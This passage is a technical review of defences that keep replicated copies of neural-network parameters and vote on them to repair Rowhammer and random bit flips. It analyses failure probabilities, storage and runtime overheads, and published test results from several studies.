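Flad and colleagues advise hardware designers to prefer whole-value voting because they consider bitwise voting highly vulnerable to faults that corrupt several bits at once. That advice is a poor fit for stored parameters with scattered flips. If every bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, about 0.28% of 32-bit parameters end up with a different value in each of their three copies, and a whole-value vote can't repair them. A bitwise vote returns a wrong value for about 0.01% of parameters. A whole-value vote returns a wrong value almost as often, because most of these errors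 occur when the same bit flips in two copies that are otherwise intact.

Bitwise voting is the better default for repairing a flipped bit. A program can also reload the tensor as a precaution if all three copies of a value differ. If the framework stores its biases in floating point, as PyTorch does, the program should compare the raw bits, because a flip can turn a floating-point number into NaN ("not a number"), which doesn't equal even itself.

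Abumandour's thesis doesn't specify whether the vote compares whole values or individual bits. In the background chapter, Abumandour describes the winner of a vote as the most common value, which suggests comparing whole values. In the failure analysis, though, a vote fails when the same bit of the same parameter flips in at least two replicas, which fits a bitwise vote.

Abumandour's ResNet-8 results also suggest that the vote was bitwise. The model's high-precision tensors take up 1.4 KB, or about 350 parameters. With 32 random flips across three replicas, roughly 60% of runs should have at least one parameter with different errors in two replicas. Yet only 0.4% of the runs with voting lost 10% of their accuracy. A whole-value vote without a good fallback would probably have done worse.

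### When to vote

Voting once, when the program loads the model, achieves little because all three replicas have just come from the same file, and Rowhammer can affect them only after they are in DRAM. In the attack that Abumandour and colleagues ran on a real computer, the attacker arranged for the victim's parameters to load into weak memory and flipped bits afterwards, so a vote at loading would have found no errors.

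Abumandour's program votes during inference, so it can catch flips that happen at any time between one input and the next. On a simulated device with a 1 GHz processor and 256 MB of low-power memory, voting increased running time by an average of 0.3% over six models. The largest increase was 1.36%, for DS-CNN.

A program could also vote on a timer, even when it has no input to process, which engineers call scrubbing. Flad and colleagues describe its use in reprogrammable chips, where a circuit continuously reads the memory that holds the chip's configuration and reloads any part that radiation has damaged. In a model that waits hours between inputs, scrubbing would repair a damaged replica before a second flip could add to the damage, but a model that runs many times a second gains little from it.

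Even with a vote at every inference, a bit can flip after the program has checked it and before the layer uses it. The length of this gap depends on where the program keeps the winning value. If the program votes on a bias and immediately adds the winning value from a processor register, Rowhammer cannot change it. If the program checks the whole model at the start and then reads the parameters from DRAM again, the biases of the last layer stay exposed for nearly the whole inference.

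That can be long enough for a flip. The 4,800 activations needed on newer LPDDR4 chips take about a quarter of a millisecond, at roughly 50 nanoseconds each. Even a short inference can last longer than that, although an attacker first needs to find a weak cell and get the right data onto it.

Voting at every use would close the gap between the vote and the computation, but a convolutional layer adds the same bias at every position of its output, so the program would repeat the vote many times. A reasonable compromise is to vote once per layer, just before the layer runs, and keep the winning values in the processor's cache, where Rowhammer can't flip bits. The thesis doesn't specify how long its program holds a value between the vote and the computation.

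The voting code and the addresses of the replicas are also stored in DRAM. Software voting usually has only one copy of its code, so a bit flip there could disable the protection. Lyons and Vanderkulk addressed a similar problem by using three voting circuits, so that a single broken one couldn't make the machine fail.

### How often the vote fails

Suppose each stored bit flips with probability p between two votes, independently of the others, which may not hold if the attacker knows about the copies. A bitwise vote among three replicas gets a bit wrong if two or three of them have flipped. There are three ways for exactly two to flip, each with probability p²(1 − p), and one way for all three to flip, with probability p³. The total is

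3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

This is Lyons and Vanderkulk's formula rewritten in terms of the chance of failure, p = 1 − R. At p = 0.001, it gives about 3 × 10^-6, so voting makes a wrong bit more than 300 times rarer. The improvement grows as p shrinks, because the chance of error falls roughly in proportion to p² with voting but only in proportion to p without it.

With five replicas, at least three have to flip. There are ten ways to choose three out of five, so the probability is

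10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 10p³,

or 10^-8 at p = 0.001. In general, an odd number N of replicas can tolerate (N − 1)/2 flips of the same bit. Flad and colleagues consider more than three replicas rarely worth the cost in hardware, where every replica is another working circuit and the voting circuit also grows. For stored bits, going from three replicas to five makes a wrong bit another 300 times rarer at this flip rate, at the price of two more copies.

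A model fails if the vote gets the wrong answer on a bit that matters. Let V be the number of fragile bits, meaning bits that would each reduce accuracy by at least 10% in relative terms if they were wrong. If f is the probability that the vote gets one bit wrong, the probability of at least one wrong fragile bit is

1 − (1 − f)^V ≈ Vf,

as long as Vf is small.

Abumandour estimates that, at p = 0.001, an attack on ResNet-50 succeeds with probability 10^-3 with three replicas and about 10^-6 with five. The formulas give the same figures, to the nearest power of ten, if ResNet-50 has between about 105 and 316 fragile bits. With 200 fragile bits, they give 6 × 10^-4 and 2 × 10^-6. Going from three replicas to five lowers the probability by a factor of 1,000 in the thesis and 300 in the formulas, a difference that rounding can explain.

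A flip rate of 0.001 (1,000 flips per million bits) is high, about 30 times the median in the survey of DDR4 modules. For that rate and the survey's median and maximum, the table gives the probability that at least one of 200 fragile bits is wrong if every flippable cell flips.

| Flips per million bits | One replica | Three replicas | Five replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0.7% | 6.5 × 10^-7 | 7 × 10^-11 |
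| 1,000 | 18% | 6 × 10^-4 | 2 × 10^-6 |
| 2,065 | 34% | 2.6 × 10^-3 | 1.8 × 10^-5 |

These results depend heavily on V, and 200 seems low for ResNet-50. Its high-precision tensors contain about 900,000 bits, so at p = 0.001 a three-way vote would leave two or three of them wrong on average. The estimate stays near 10^-3 only because setting V to 200 assumes that about one bit in 4,500 is fragile.

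Abumandour's attack on the unprotected model suggests a larger number. Sixteen random flips in those tensors cut accuracy by 10% in 19.8% of runs. If each flip acted independently, about 1.4% of the bits would be fragile, or roughly 12,000, and the three-way vote would fail nearly 4% of the time. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because some of those runs must have failed from the combined effect of several flips, but 10^-3 still looks optimistic.

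A smaller model can have fewer fragile bits in total even if a larger share of its bits is fragile. ResNet-8 has about 11,000 high-precision bits. If half of them were fragile, three-way voting at p = 0.001 would fail 1.7% of the time and five-way voting about 0.006% of the time.

### Errors that voting on stored values can't catch

Voting on stored copies only makes it likely that a layer receives the right parameters. If the processor then multiplies incorrectly, or a flip changes an intermediate result in memory, the output can be wrong even though all three copies are intact. Voting also can't detect damage that occurred before the program made the copies. If the file on disk is corrupt, all three copies will contain the same wrong value.

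Lyons and Vanderkulk tripled the modules that did the work, so their vote covered errors in computation as well as storage. A program has to repeat the calculation to get the same protection in software. Flad and colleagues describe a processor design that runs two copies of a task and starts a third only if the first two disagree. This design performed 33% better than running three copies all the time. The thesis treats computation errors as a separate problem and cites a method for convolutional networks that can add 48% to running time.

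Another approach is to check the model's answers with a second model. Abumandour and colleagues tested one such defence, DeepDyve, against their attack. It flagged more than 96% of inputs after the attack but couldn't restore the correct outputs.

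## How much storage do the copies take?

If a program keeps N replicas of a fraction f of a model, the storage overhead is

(N − 1)f + m.

Here f is a share of the model's bytes, not of its parameter count. The term m is the storage needed to record which parameters have copies, also as a share of the model. The replica count includes the original, which isn't extra storage, so three replicas take 2f + m of extra storage and five take 4f + m.

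### High-precision tensors

Abumandour lists the sizes of seven INT8 models and of their 32-bit tensors, where random bit flips cause most of their damage. Six are the models from the earlier tests, and the seventh is GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these sizes, with m set to zero and 1 MB equal to 1,024 KB.

| Model | Size | 32-bit tensors | Listed share | Three replicas | Five replicas |
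|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | 56 KB | 2.3 KB | 4.1% | 8.2% | 16.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 325 KB | 10.6 KB | 3.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |
| AutoEncoder | 270 KB | 6.5 KB | 2.4% | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| ResNet-8 | 96 KB | 1.4 KB | 1.5% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 7.3 MB | 41 KB | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 MB | 111.3 KB | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 | 124 MB | 432 KB | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

MobileNetV1's listed share doesn't match its sizes, since 10.6 KB out of 325 KB is 3.3%, not 3.7%. Its overhead with three replicas is 6.5% if the share is wrong, or 7.4% if one of the sizes is wrong. DS-CNN has the highest overhead either way. Doubling GPT-2's listed share gives 0.6%, which differs slightly from the table because of rounding.

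Abumandour gives a mean overhead of 3.7%, which is twice the average of the listed shares. Calculating the mean from the sizes gives 3.6%. Neither figure is much use for predicting another model's overhead, because both count a 56 KB model as much as a 124 MB one. The copies would add only 0.7% to the seven models' combined size. Ranking the models by the bytes added nearly reverses their order by percentage. DS-CNN has the highest percentage, but its copies take only 4.6 KB, while GPT-2's take 864 KB.

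The share falls in larger models because the number of weights grows faster than the number of biases as a network gets wider. In a convolutional layer with c input channels and k × k kernels, each output channel has ck² one-byte weights and a single four-byte bias, so the biases take up 4/(ck²) as much room as the weights. With 3 × 3 kernels, this ratio is 0.7% for 64 input channels and less than 0.1% for 512.

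DS-CNN and MobileNetV1 are at the top of the table because they use depthwise convolutions, in which each kernel reads only one channel. This saves a lot of computation, but a 3 × 3 kernel then has nine bytes of weights and four bytes of bias, so biases make up 31% of the layer. Copies add proportionally more storage to these models because their designers have already removed so many weights.

### What the percentages count

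The 9.7% share of 32-bit parameters that Abumandour and colleagues give for DS-CNN is more than twice the 4.1% in the thesis, but both figures can be right. The DS-CNN in the newer paper has about 22,600 parameters. If roughly 590 of them are 32-bit values, those take up 2.3 KB of the roughly 24 KB of parameters. The thesis divides the same 2.3 KB by the whole 56 KB model, which presumably also includes a description of the layers and the quantisation scales. Two extra copies therefore add 8.2% to the model but 19.4% to its parameters. The 19.4% figure is fairer to compare with defences whose overhead is a share of the weights.

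Abumandour gives ResNet-50's overhead as 1.25% with three replicas and 2.1% with five. These figures are three and five times the size of the region, so they include the original, and the extra storage is about 0.8% and 1.7%. The 8.2% for DS-CNN counts only the extra copies, so comparing it directly with the 1.25% would understate the difference between the two models.

Soroush and colleagues report an overhead of 1% for keeping three copies of the most relevant 1% of the weights in AlexNet and VGG16. The overhead should be 2%, because each protected weight needs two extra copies. The same calculation gives their figure of 200% for tripling every weight. For AlexNet, which takes up 242 MB, the extra copies need 4.8 MB, twice the 2.4 MB that a 1% overhead implies. The reported 1% is most likely the share of weights protected.

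This also affects Soroush and colleagues' comparison with ranking by magnitude. They limited accuracy loss to 5% at a bit error rate of 10^-4, and report that magnitude-based copying needed 21% more storage for AlexNet and 16% more for VGG16. If these figures are also shares of protected weights, the true overheads are 42% and 32%. If they already count both extra copies, the advantage of choosing by relevance is only about half as large as it appears from the published numbers.

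Some overhead figures for TMR measure extra computation, not storage. In *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators*, Gambardella, Kappauf and colleagues (2019) tripled only the channels whose failure would do the most harm, to protect image classifiers from permanent faults in the circuits that run them. They counted the extra multiply-and-add operations. In a network with one-bit weights and activations, tripling 70 of the 1,920 channels kept any single faulty channel from lowering accuracy by more than two percentage points, but it added 50% to the operations. With two-bit activations and a limit of half a point, the increase was 186%. A program that copies stored parameters doesn't add these operations, because each layer still runs only once.

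Sometimes a usable copy already exists. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) protects models on graphics processors (GPUs) by comparing the parameters in GPU memory with the copy in the computer's main memory. By the formula, a full second copy has a storage overhead of 100%, but it takes no extra GPU memory, and no extra main memory if the program would have kept it anyway. Two replicas are enough for repair because Zheng and colleagues assume that other methods keep the main memory free of flips. That assumption can't be used when the defence is meant to protect against Rowhammer in main memory.

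Abumandour describes the defence as fully compatible with existing model files, so the program can make the copies when it loads the model, and they take up main memory rather than disk space. Operating systems usually allocate that memory in pages of 4 KiB. If a defender wants each extra copy on its own page, DS-CNN's two copies take 8 KiB instead of 4.6 KB, and the overhead rises from 8.2% to about 14%. Rounding up to whole pages adds little overhead for ResNet-50, because its region fills many pages.

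### Copying every weight, or every sign bit

Storing two extra copies of all of ResNet-50's parameters would take 52 MB, compared with about 223 KB for its 32-bit tensors alone. Copying only the sign bits of all the weights would need an amount of storage between these. Galil and colleagues mention this option but warn that it "multiplies memory and bandwidth".

The copies take less storage than that warning suggests. Two extra copies of every sign bit add 25% to an INT8 model, as before, but only 6.25% to an FP32 model, because each FP32 weight is four times as large. In either format, the copies add two bits per weight, or 5.9 MB for a network with 23.5 million weights, about the size of ResNet-50.

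These figures apply when the program packs eight sign bits into each byte. If it stores each copied bit in its own byte instead, protecting the signs of an INT8 model takes as much extra storage as copying the whole model twice. Packing saves space, but the program then has to extract each bit before voting.

In an FP32 model, flipping the top exponent bit is more dangerous than flipping the sign bit, so a defender would want copies of both, which would take 12.5% extra storage. The range check described earlier removes most of the danger from the exponent bit and stores only two extra numbers, so copying exponent bits is hard to justify.

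### Recording which weights have copies

A program that copies a few scattered weights also has to store their locations. Soroush and colleagues don't count these locations in their overhead, but they can take more space than the copies.

Suppose a defender protects 1% of the weights in an INT8 model. For each protected weight, the two extra copies take two bytes and a 32-bit address takes four. The copies therefore add 2% to the model's size and the addresses add 4%, for a total of 6%. In an FP32 model, the copies take eight bytes per protected weight and the address still takes four, so they add 2% and 1%, for a total of 3%.

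Two other formats can make the list smaller. A bitmap has one bit for every weight in the model, set to 1 if the weight has copies. Its size doesn't depend on how many weights the defender protects, so it takes less room than 32-bit addresses only when more than one weight in 32 has copies. The defender can instead store the distance from each protected weight to the next. If the protected 1% are scattered at random, the average distance is 100 and most distances fit in one byte. A few need more, so the list takes about 1.1 bytes per protected weight.

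| Record for 1% of the weights | Total overhead, INT8 | Total overhead, FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies alone, no record | 2% | 2% |
| Bitmap | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| 32-bit addresses | 6% | 3% |
| Distances in one byte | 3.1% | 2.3% |

No method of recording which weights were copied can take much less space than storing the distances between them. Identifying a random 1% of a model's weights takes at least 8.1 bits per chosen weight on average, or about one byte.

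The list takes up an even larger share of the added storage if the program copies only the sign bits of the chosen weights, as Galil and colleagues suggest. Each protected weight then needs two bits for the copies and 32 bits for its address. Protecting 1% of an INT8 model this way adds 4.25% to its storage. Copying every sign bit needs no list but adds 25%, about six times as much. If more than about 6% of the weights need protection, copying every sign bit takes less room.

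Bit flips in the address list can also do damage. If a flip changes a stored address, the program reads the wrong weight as its first replica. The two extra copies agree with each other and outvote it, so the program overwrites a healthy weight with a value that belongs somewhere else. Protecting the list as well would prevent this, but keeping three replicas of each 32-bit address raises the overhead for 1% of an INT8 model from 6% to 14%, more than Abumandour's worst case. Storing distances between addresses instead takes less space, but one wrong distance shifts every address after it.

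High-precision parameters need almost none of this extra storage because each tensor is one unbroken block. A starting address and a length take eight bytes per tensor, so a network with 50 protected tensors needs 400 bytes, or 0.0015% of a 26 MB model. A program that already keeps this information to run the model only has to record where the copies are. Three replicas of the table would take 1,200 bytes.

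A defender protecting 8-bit weights could get some of the same benefit by copying whole kernels or channels. This takes one address per block instead of one per weight, but it also copies weights that don't need protection. A 3 × 3 kernel for one input channel has nine weights, so two extra copies and a 32-bit address take 22 bytes. Copying weights individually takes six bytes for each one, including its address. Copying the whole kernel therefore takes less storage only if at least four of its nine weights need protection.

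### Smaller replicas

The copies can be less precise than the original. *Approximated Triple Modular Redundancy of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Residual Quantization* (Saikawa and Tomioka, 2024) combines an 8-bit convolutional layer with two copies whose weights have three to seven bits. The aim was to reduce circuit size and power use, but the idea would also save storage. Two exact copies of an 8-bit layer's weights add 200% to the storage they need, while two 4-bit copies add 100% and two 3-bit copies add 75%.

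All three layers process the same input, and the system measures the average difference between the 8-bit output and each low-precision output. If both differences exceed a threshold, the system treats the 8-bit layer as faulty and uses a low-precision output instead. If only one does, that low-precision copy is probably at fault, and the system keeps the 8-bit output. A simple majority vote doesn't work because rounding makes the three versions differ even without a fault.

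Saikawa and Tomioka tested this in software on ResNet-20, which was 91.8% accurate on CIFAR-10. They flipped bits in one layer's output values at rates from 1% to 20%. The table shows the model's accuracy at the 20% rate for the four layers they chose for repair.

| Faulty layer | No repair | 3-bit copies | 4-bit copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 39.7% | 70.3% | 89.9% |
| Early | 81.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
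| Middle | 84.0% | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| Late | 66.2% | 91.2% | 91.9% |

Three or four bits were enough almost everywhere except the first layer. But the repairs worked best when the damage was severe. With flips in 10% of the first layer's values, 3-bit copies raised accuracy only from 67.0% to 67.3%. The error-detection threshold has to be high enough that rounding rarely triggers it (Saikawa and Tomioka allowed one false alarm in 1,000), so errors not much larger than the rounding go undetected. An exact copy reveals any difference, even in the lowest bit.

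They also tried residual quantisation, in which the copy stores a rounded value and a second rounded value for the remaining error. With 4-bit copies, this raised accuracy in the first-layer test from 89.9% to 92.3%. For the late layer, it slightly reduced accuracy. Two 4-bit values take as much room as an INT8 weight, so this method saves no storage over an exact copy.

All of these flips were in the layers' outputs, not in stored weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about memory faults. The method also runs every protected layer three times, though two of the runs use arithmetic that takes less computation. The repeated runs make sense for a chip whose circuits may fail, but they are a lot of computation for repairing a few parameters in memory.

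A simpler way to shrink the copies of a 32-bit bias is to leave out its lowest bits. The program can then vote bit by bit on the rest, without a threshold. In the earlier example, the bias had a scale of 0.0005 and the layer's outputs moved in steps of 0.05. If each extra copy keeps only the top 24 bits, flips in the eight unprotected bits can change the bias by at most 0.13, which is less than three output steps. DS-CNN's overhead would fall from 8.2% to 6.2%. Keeping only the top 16 bits would halve the overhead but leave bit 15 unprotected, and flips in that bit were harmful in the example. For tensors this small, exact copies are probably worth the extra storage.

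### Running time

Abumandour measured the slowdown from voting by running six of the seven models, all except GPT-2, on gem5, a detailed hardware simulator. The slowdown averaged 0.3% and was 1.36% for DS-CNN. The simulated processor used the RISC-V instruction set and executed instructions in order, with 32 KB caches for instructions and data. The memory was 256 MB of LPDDR3, an older type of low-power DRAM, running at 800 MHz.

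For the average to be as low as 0.3%, the five models other than DS-CNN must have slowed down by only about 0.1% each.

Voting adds little computation. A bitwise vote takes five logic operations and two extra reads. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, 3 × 3 kernels and a 16 × 16 output performs 9.4 million multiplications but has only 64 biases, so voting once on each bias takes 320 logic operations. Even voting every time the layer adds a bias would take about 82,000, less than 1% of the number of multiplications.

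A depthwise layer, by contrast, needs only nine multiplications per output, so the five logic operations for voting add substantially to the work if the program votes at every use. This may help explain why DS-CNN slowed down most, as may its large share of 32-bit parameters.

On a device like the simulated one, the main reason to copy only some weights is the extra work for the processor, rather than the space. Three full copies of ResNet-50 take 78 MB, which would fit in 256 MB of memory, although three copies of GPT-2 would not. But voting on every weight would make the processor fetch three times as many weights and vote on each one. Even the simpler range check added 2.46% overhead on FP32 models.

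The 0.3% may not carry over to faster hardware. An accelerator that performs many multiplications at once finishes a layer sooner, so votes that run one at a time on an ordinary processor would take up a larger share of the total time. Zheng and colleagues reduce this problem on GPUs by checking one layer's parameters while the next layer is running. A separate copying unit sends the parameters back to main memory for comparison, and if they differ, the system restarts the computation from the faulty layer. The whole system, which also protects inputs and intermediate results, adds less than 9% to the time the model takes to produce an answer.

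## How well does copying hold up in tests?

In the main test of Abumandour's defence, DS-CNN without copies lost at least a tenth of its accuracy in all 1,000 runs with 32 random bit flips. With three replicas of the 32-bit tensors, the same number of flips caused a loss that large in four of 1,000 runs. How far such a result applies to a real device depends on where the flips occur in the test and how damage is defined.

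### Real and simulated flips

Most researchers simulate bit flips with a program that changes some bits in the stored parameters, runs the model on test data and records the accuracy. These tests are easy to repeat thousands of times, but researchers usually assume that any bit can flip, which Abumandour and colleagues call ideal placement. They also tried their attack on unprotected models in two more demanding ways.

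For one of these, they also simulated the memory by generating random maps of the weak cells in 1 GiB of DRAM. Bits could flip only in weak cells. They used 400 maps for each setting and varied the share of weak cells from 0.01 to 10 per million bits. Even at the lowest share, the attack reduced accuracy to chance in up to 84% of runs, depending on the network.

The other test used real Rowhammer flips on a desktop PC. The attacker scanned 1 GiB of memory for weak cells and steered the victim's parameters onto 16 vulnerable pages of 4 KiB each. In five convolutional networks, an average of 2.7 to 11.7 flips landed in the targeted tensors each time the victim loaded the model. These flips cut ResNet-50's median accuracy from 96.1% to 21.6%. With 128 pages, the highest average was 17.2 flips. Real flips can also hit data that a simulation leaves out, such as the memory allocator's own records,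 and with 16 pages the victim program crashed in fewer than 3% of cases.

All the tests of protection below used simulated flips. The desktop results still help in judging them, because they suggest that 32 flips is a generous number to assume for an attack on a network of this size, at least on that machine.

Some tests use a fixed number of flips, and others use a bit error rate, the share of stored bits that flip. The same number of flips can mean very different rates: 32 flips are about 1,700 per million bits in DS-CNN's 2.3 KB of 32-bit tensors, but 35 per million in ResNet-50's 111.3 KB. A fixed number suits tests of an attacker who has time for only a limited number of flips, while a rate suits tests of radiation or of a memory module with a known share of weak cells. The choice affects how well copying performs in a test, because three replicas take up three times as much memory and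 so receive three times as many flips at the same rate.

Researchers often measure damage as a relative drop in accuracy,

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 72% is a relative drop of 10%. Large relative drops are hard to compare between tasks because the accuracy of guessing depends on the task. When reduced to guessing, a model that starts at 80% on ten equally common classes loses 87.5% of its accuracy, while MobileNetV1, which detects whether a picture contains a person, starts at 84.2% and loses about 41%.

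Two other common measures are the number of flips needed to reduce a model to guessing and the attack success rate, which is the share of runs that cross a chosen threshold within a chosen number of flips. The threshold can change which attack looks stronger. The attack by Abumandour and colleagues succeeded more often than DeepHammer in all 24 combinations of network and simulated memory when the threshold was chance accuracy, but DeepHammer did better in four of them when the threshold was a 10% relative drop in accuracy. The 10% threshold is a harder test for a defence, which must then prevent moderate damage as well as collapse.

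### The test of three replicas

Abumandour used the 10% threshold. In the runs with voting, the flips were equally likely to land in any of the three replicas, so the copies were as exposed as the originals. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | 32 flips, no copies | 32 flips, three replicas | 16 flips, no copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | 100.0% | 0.4% | 99.8% |
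| ResNet-8 | 100.0% | 0.4% | 99.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 99.0% | 0.7% | 88.9% |
| AutoEncoder | 97.2% | 0.0% | 91.5% |
| MobileNetV1 | 89.8% | 0.0% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 52.8% | 0.0% | 19.8% |

This is strong evidence that voting works against scattered flips in the 32-bit tensors, but a result of 0.0% doesn't rule out failure. If a model fails in none of 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

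Every flip in this test landed in a protected tensor or one of its copies. The results therefore measure how well the vote repairs damage, but not how well the whole model withstands faults, because the vote would not repair flips in the 8-bit weights.

The test also assumes that weak cells are spread evenly through memory. Abumandour acknowledges that the operating system could place the replicas in a more vulnerable region, which would raise the attack's success rate. An attacker who aims at matching bits would raise it much further.

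### How often should two flips match?

A simple estimate can show whether these failure rates are plausible. A bitwise vote goes wrong only if the same bit flips in at least two replicas. Suppose each replica has M bits, so that the three together have 3M. Wherever one flip lands, only two other bits correspond to it, one in each of the other replicas. A second flip therefore matches it with a probability of about 2/(3M). K flips form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of matches is

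K(K − 1)/2 × 2/(3M) = K(K − 1)/(3M).

DS-CNN has about 18,800 protected bits. With 32 flips, the formula gives 992/56,400, or about 18 matches per 1,000 runs. The next table shows the same calculation for all six models, using the sizes Abumandour lists for their 32-bit tensors.

| Model | Bits in each replica | Expected matches in 1,000 runs | Failed runs in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 11,500 | 29 | 4 |
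| DS-CNN | 18,800 | 18 | 4 |
| AutoEncoder | 53,200 | 6 | 0 |
| MobileNetV1 | 86,800 | 4 | 0 |
| DenseNet121 | 336,000 | 1 | 7 |
| ResNet-50 | 912,000 | 0.4 | 0 |

A match does harm only if it falls on a fragile bit, so there should be fewer failures than matches. Without copies, 16 flips damaged DS-CNN and ResNet-8 in 99.8% of runs. If the flips acted independently, about a third of the protected bits in both models would have to be fragile. We would then expect roughly six failures for DS-CNN and nine for ResNet-8, but the test found four for each. These estimates are probably a little high because some of the unprotected runs must have failed from several flips combined. The same method predicts about one failure for AutoEncoder and almost none for MobileNetV1 or ResNet-50, which fits the results.

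The DenseNet121 results don't fit the formula, which predicts about one match in 1,000 runs, because seven runs failed. Even if every match caused a failure, the chance of seven or more failures would be less than 1 in 10,000.

Abumandour attributes the failures to the three affected models being so vulnerable that a match is likely to do serious damage. This explains why a match would harm DenseNet121, but not why seven matches would occur. If the program compared whole values, DenseNet121 would have potentially harmful coincidences in about 3% of runs, enough to account for the seven failures, but the ResNet-8 results discussed earlier suggest that the program votes on each bit separately.

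Another possibility is that the test covered a region smaller than the listed 41 KB. The region would have to be about 6 KB for the expected number of matches to be seven, but the thesis gives no sign of this, and the mismatch remains unexplained. A failure rate of 0.7% is still much better than 99.0%, but it is safer to plan with the measured rate than with the lower rate from the formula.

The formula also shows how much the results depend on the choice of 32 flips. The protected models take up three times as much memory, so the same number of flips gave them only a third of the unprotected models' bit error rate. At an equal rate, they would have received 96 flips. The number of matches grows roughly with the square of the number of flips, so there would be about nine times as many matches, and the failure rate of DS-CNN and ResNet-8 would rise from 0.4% to around 4%.

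In another respect, the test is probably harsher than a real attack, because it appears to place all 32 flips before the vote can repair any of them. Rowhammer flips can take a long time to produce, so a device that runs its model often would repair most of them as they occurred. If only two flips occurred between consecutive votes, the same 32 flips would produce 31 times fewer matches.

ResNet-50 proved more fragile in later tests by Abumandour and colleagues, but that doesn't change the conclusion much, because fragility makes each match more harmful without making matches more common. If the protected region is about the same size, 32 random flips would produce a match in only about one run in 2,800.

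### Copying individually chosen weights

Choosing what to protect is easy when a defender copies whole 32-bit tensors. For the 8-bit weights, the defender has to choose individual weights to copy, so a test measures how well they were chosen as well as how well the repair works.

Galil and colleagues protected the 1% of weights they ranked highest, and also tried protecting only the top 0.001%. For each number of bit flips from one to ten, they ran progressive bit search three times against each model and averaged the relative loss of accuracy.

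| Model | No protection | 0.001% guarded | 1% guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.87% | 58.83% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.87% | 39.08% | 1.30% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.90% | 99.80% | 44.30% |
| Vision transformer | 82.30% | 40.51% | 0.21% |

The smaller list contains only about 100 weights in ResNet-18 and 250 in ResNet-50. Protecting these weights reduced the attack's impact by about a third for ResNet-18 and 58% for ResNet-50, though Galil and colleagues write that it halves the impact on both. It made practically no difference to MobileNetV2, where the list covered 30 weights. The ResNet-50 result is still impressive, given that storing two extra copies and a 32-bit address for each of the 250 8-bit weights would take only 1.5 KB.

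These figures come from a test of the list of chosen weights, not of copies. Galil and colleagues suggest protecting those weights with replicas or an error-correcting code, but they don't describe building either for this experiment or explain how they simulated the protection. They most likely treated the protected weights as impossible to flip, in which case the experiment didn't measure how often a vote would fail or account for flips in the copies themselves.

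The results also depend on whether the search avoided the guarded weights or wasted flips on them. ResNet-18's average loss of 0.00% suggests that the search wasted flips, because ten searched flips in other weights would normally do at least slight damage. If so, the test mainly shows that the ranking and the search pick out the same weights as important. An attacker who knew which weights were guarded could search only the others.

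Galil and colleagues ran a second test, without a search, on 16 networks that lost at least half of their accuracy when the signs of 100,000 random weights were flipped. They guarded between 1% and 20% of the sign bits. Guarding those of the largest weights greatly reduced the damage, while guarding randomly chosen ones hardly helped, even at 20%.

This second test is better evidence for the ranking because its flips were random, not chosen by a method that might select the same weights as the ranking. Random flips are equally likely to hit any weight, so protecting 1% of the signs stops only about 1,000 of the 100,000 flips, and much of the damage must have come from those 1,000.

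Soroush and colleagues did include voting in the AlexNet experiment described earlier. Copying the most relevant 1% of weights preserved accuracy far better than copying the largest 1%, and copying a random 1% did even worse. The summary of the paper reports an improvement of more than 60% at a bit error rate of 10^-4, presumably meaning the gap in accuracy between the methods.

They calculate bit error rate by dividing the number of flipped bits by the number of weights, not the number of stored bits. Each weight has 32 bits, so a rate of 10^-4 means about three flips per million bits. For comparison, Abumandour's runs with voting had about 12 flips per million bits in ResNet-50 and about 930 in ResNet-8.

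The published algorithm, taken literally, couldn't have produced these results. It flips only bit 29 of weights that have copies, and only once in each chosen weight. A three-way vote corrects any single damaged replica, so accuracy should have stayed the same whichever weights had copies.

The large losses must therefore have come from flips in weights without copies, but Soroush and colleagues don't say how they chose which weights to flip. If they flipped the most relevant weights in every comparison, copying by relevance was bound to protect best, since no other method had copied exactly those weights. The experiments do show that corrupting the most relevant weights is harmful and that copies can prevent that harm.

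### Protecting a whole model

Some designs copy the entire model, not just its sensitive parts. Traditional triple modular redundancy also runs all three copies, which triples the computation. On a small device with a deadline for each answer, an engineer may have to switch to a smaller, less accurate model to accommodate the extra computation.

Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues (2025), in *NAPER*, measured how much accuracy is lost when a model protected by traditional TMR must meet a deadline, and proposed an alternative. On CIFAR-100, an image test with 100 classes, an unprotected ResNet reached nearly 75% accuracy within a 200-millisecond deadline. With traditional TMR, the best model that met the deadline reached around 67%. Their system, also called NAPER, reached about 74%.

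NAPER stores two models with the same structure but different parameters, usually because engineers trained them separately. It averages their outputs, and the average tends to be more accurate than either model alone because the two make different mistakes. Three identical copies don't have this benefit because they all give the same answer.

NAPER also stores the sum of each pair of corresponding parameters, because its two models differ and can't be compared directly to find a flipped bit. Suppose a weight is 0.30 in the first model and −0.12 in the second, so the stored sum is 0.18. If a flip turns 0.30 into −0.30, the two weights add up to −0.42 instead of 0.18, which reveals a fault. NAPER then calculates a checksum for that layer in each model to find the damaged one, and recovers the weight by subtraction: 0.18 − (−0.12) = 0.30. The healthy model can keep answering during the repair.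 Floating-point rounding in the sum can leave a recovered weight slightly different from the original.

The two models and the sums use about as much memory as three copies, so the storage overhead is still around 200%. Rajagede and colleagues report that NAPER runs about 40% faster than TMR and is 4.2% more accurate. Much of the speedup probably comes from running two models instead of three, which would by itself cut the computation by a third.

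These advantages don't apply in a comparison with selective replication. Abumandour's program runs the model only once and votes on a small share of its parameters, so the engineer doesn't have to choose a smaller model. One of the other baselines in the NAPER experiments is closer to Abumandour's program, because it compares the copies' stored parameters and repairs them without voting on the copies' outputs. But the headline figures are for the comparison with traditional TMR.

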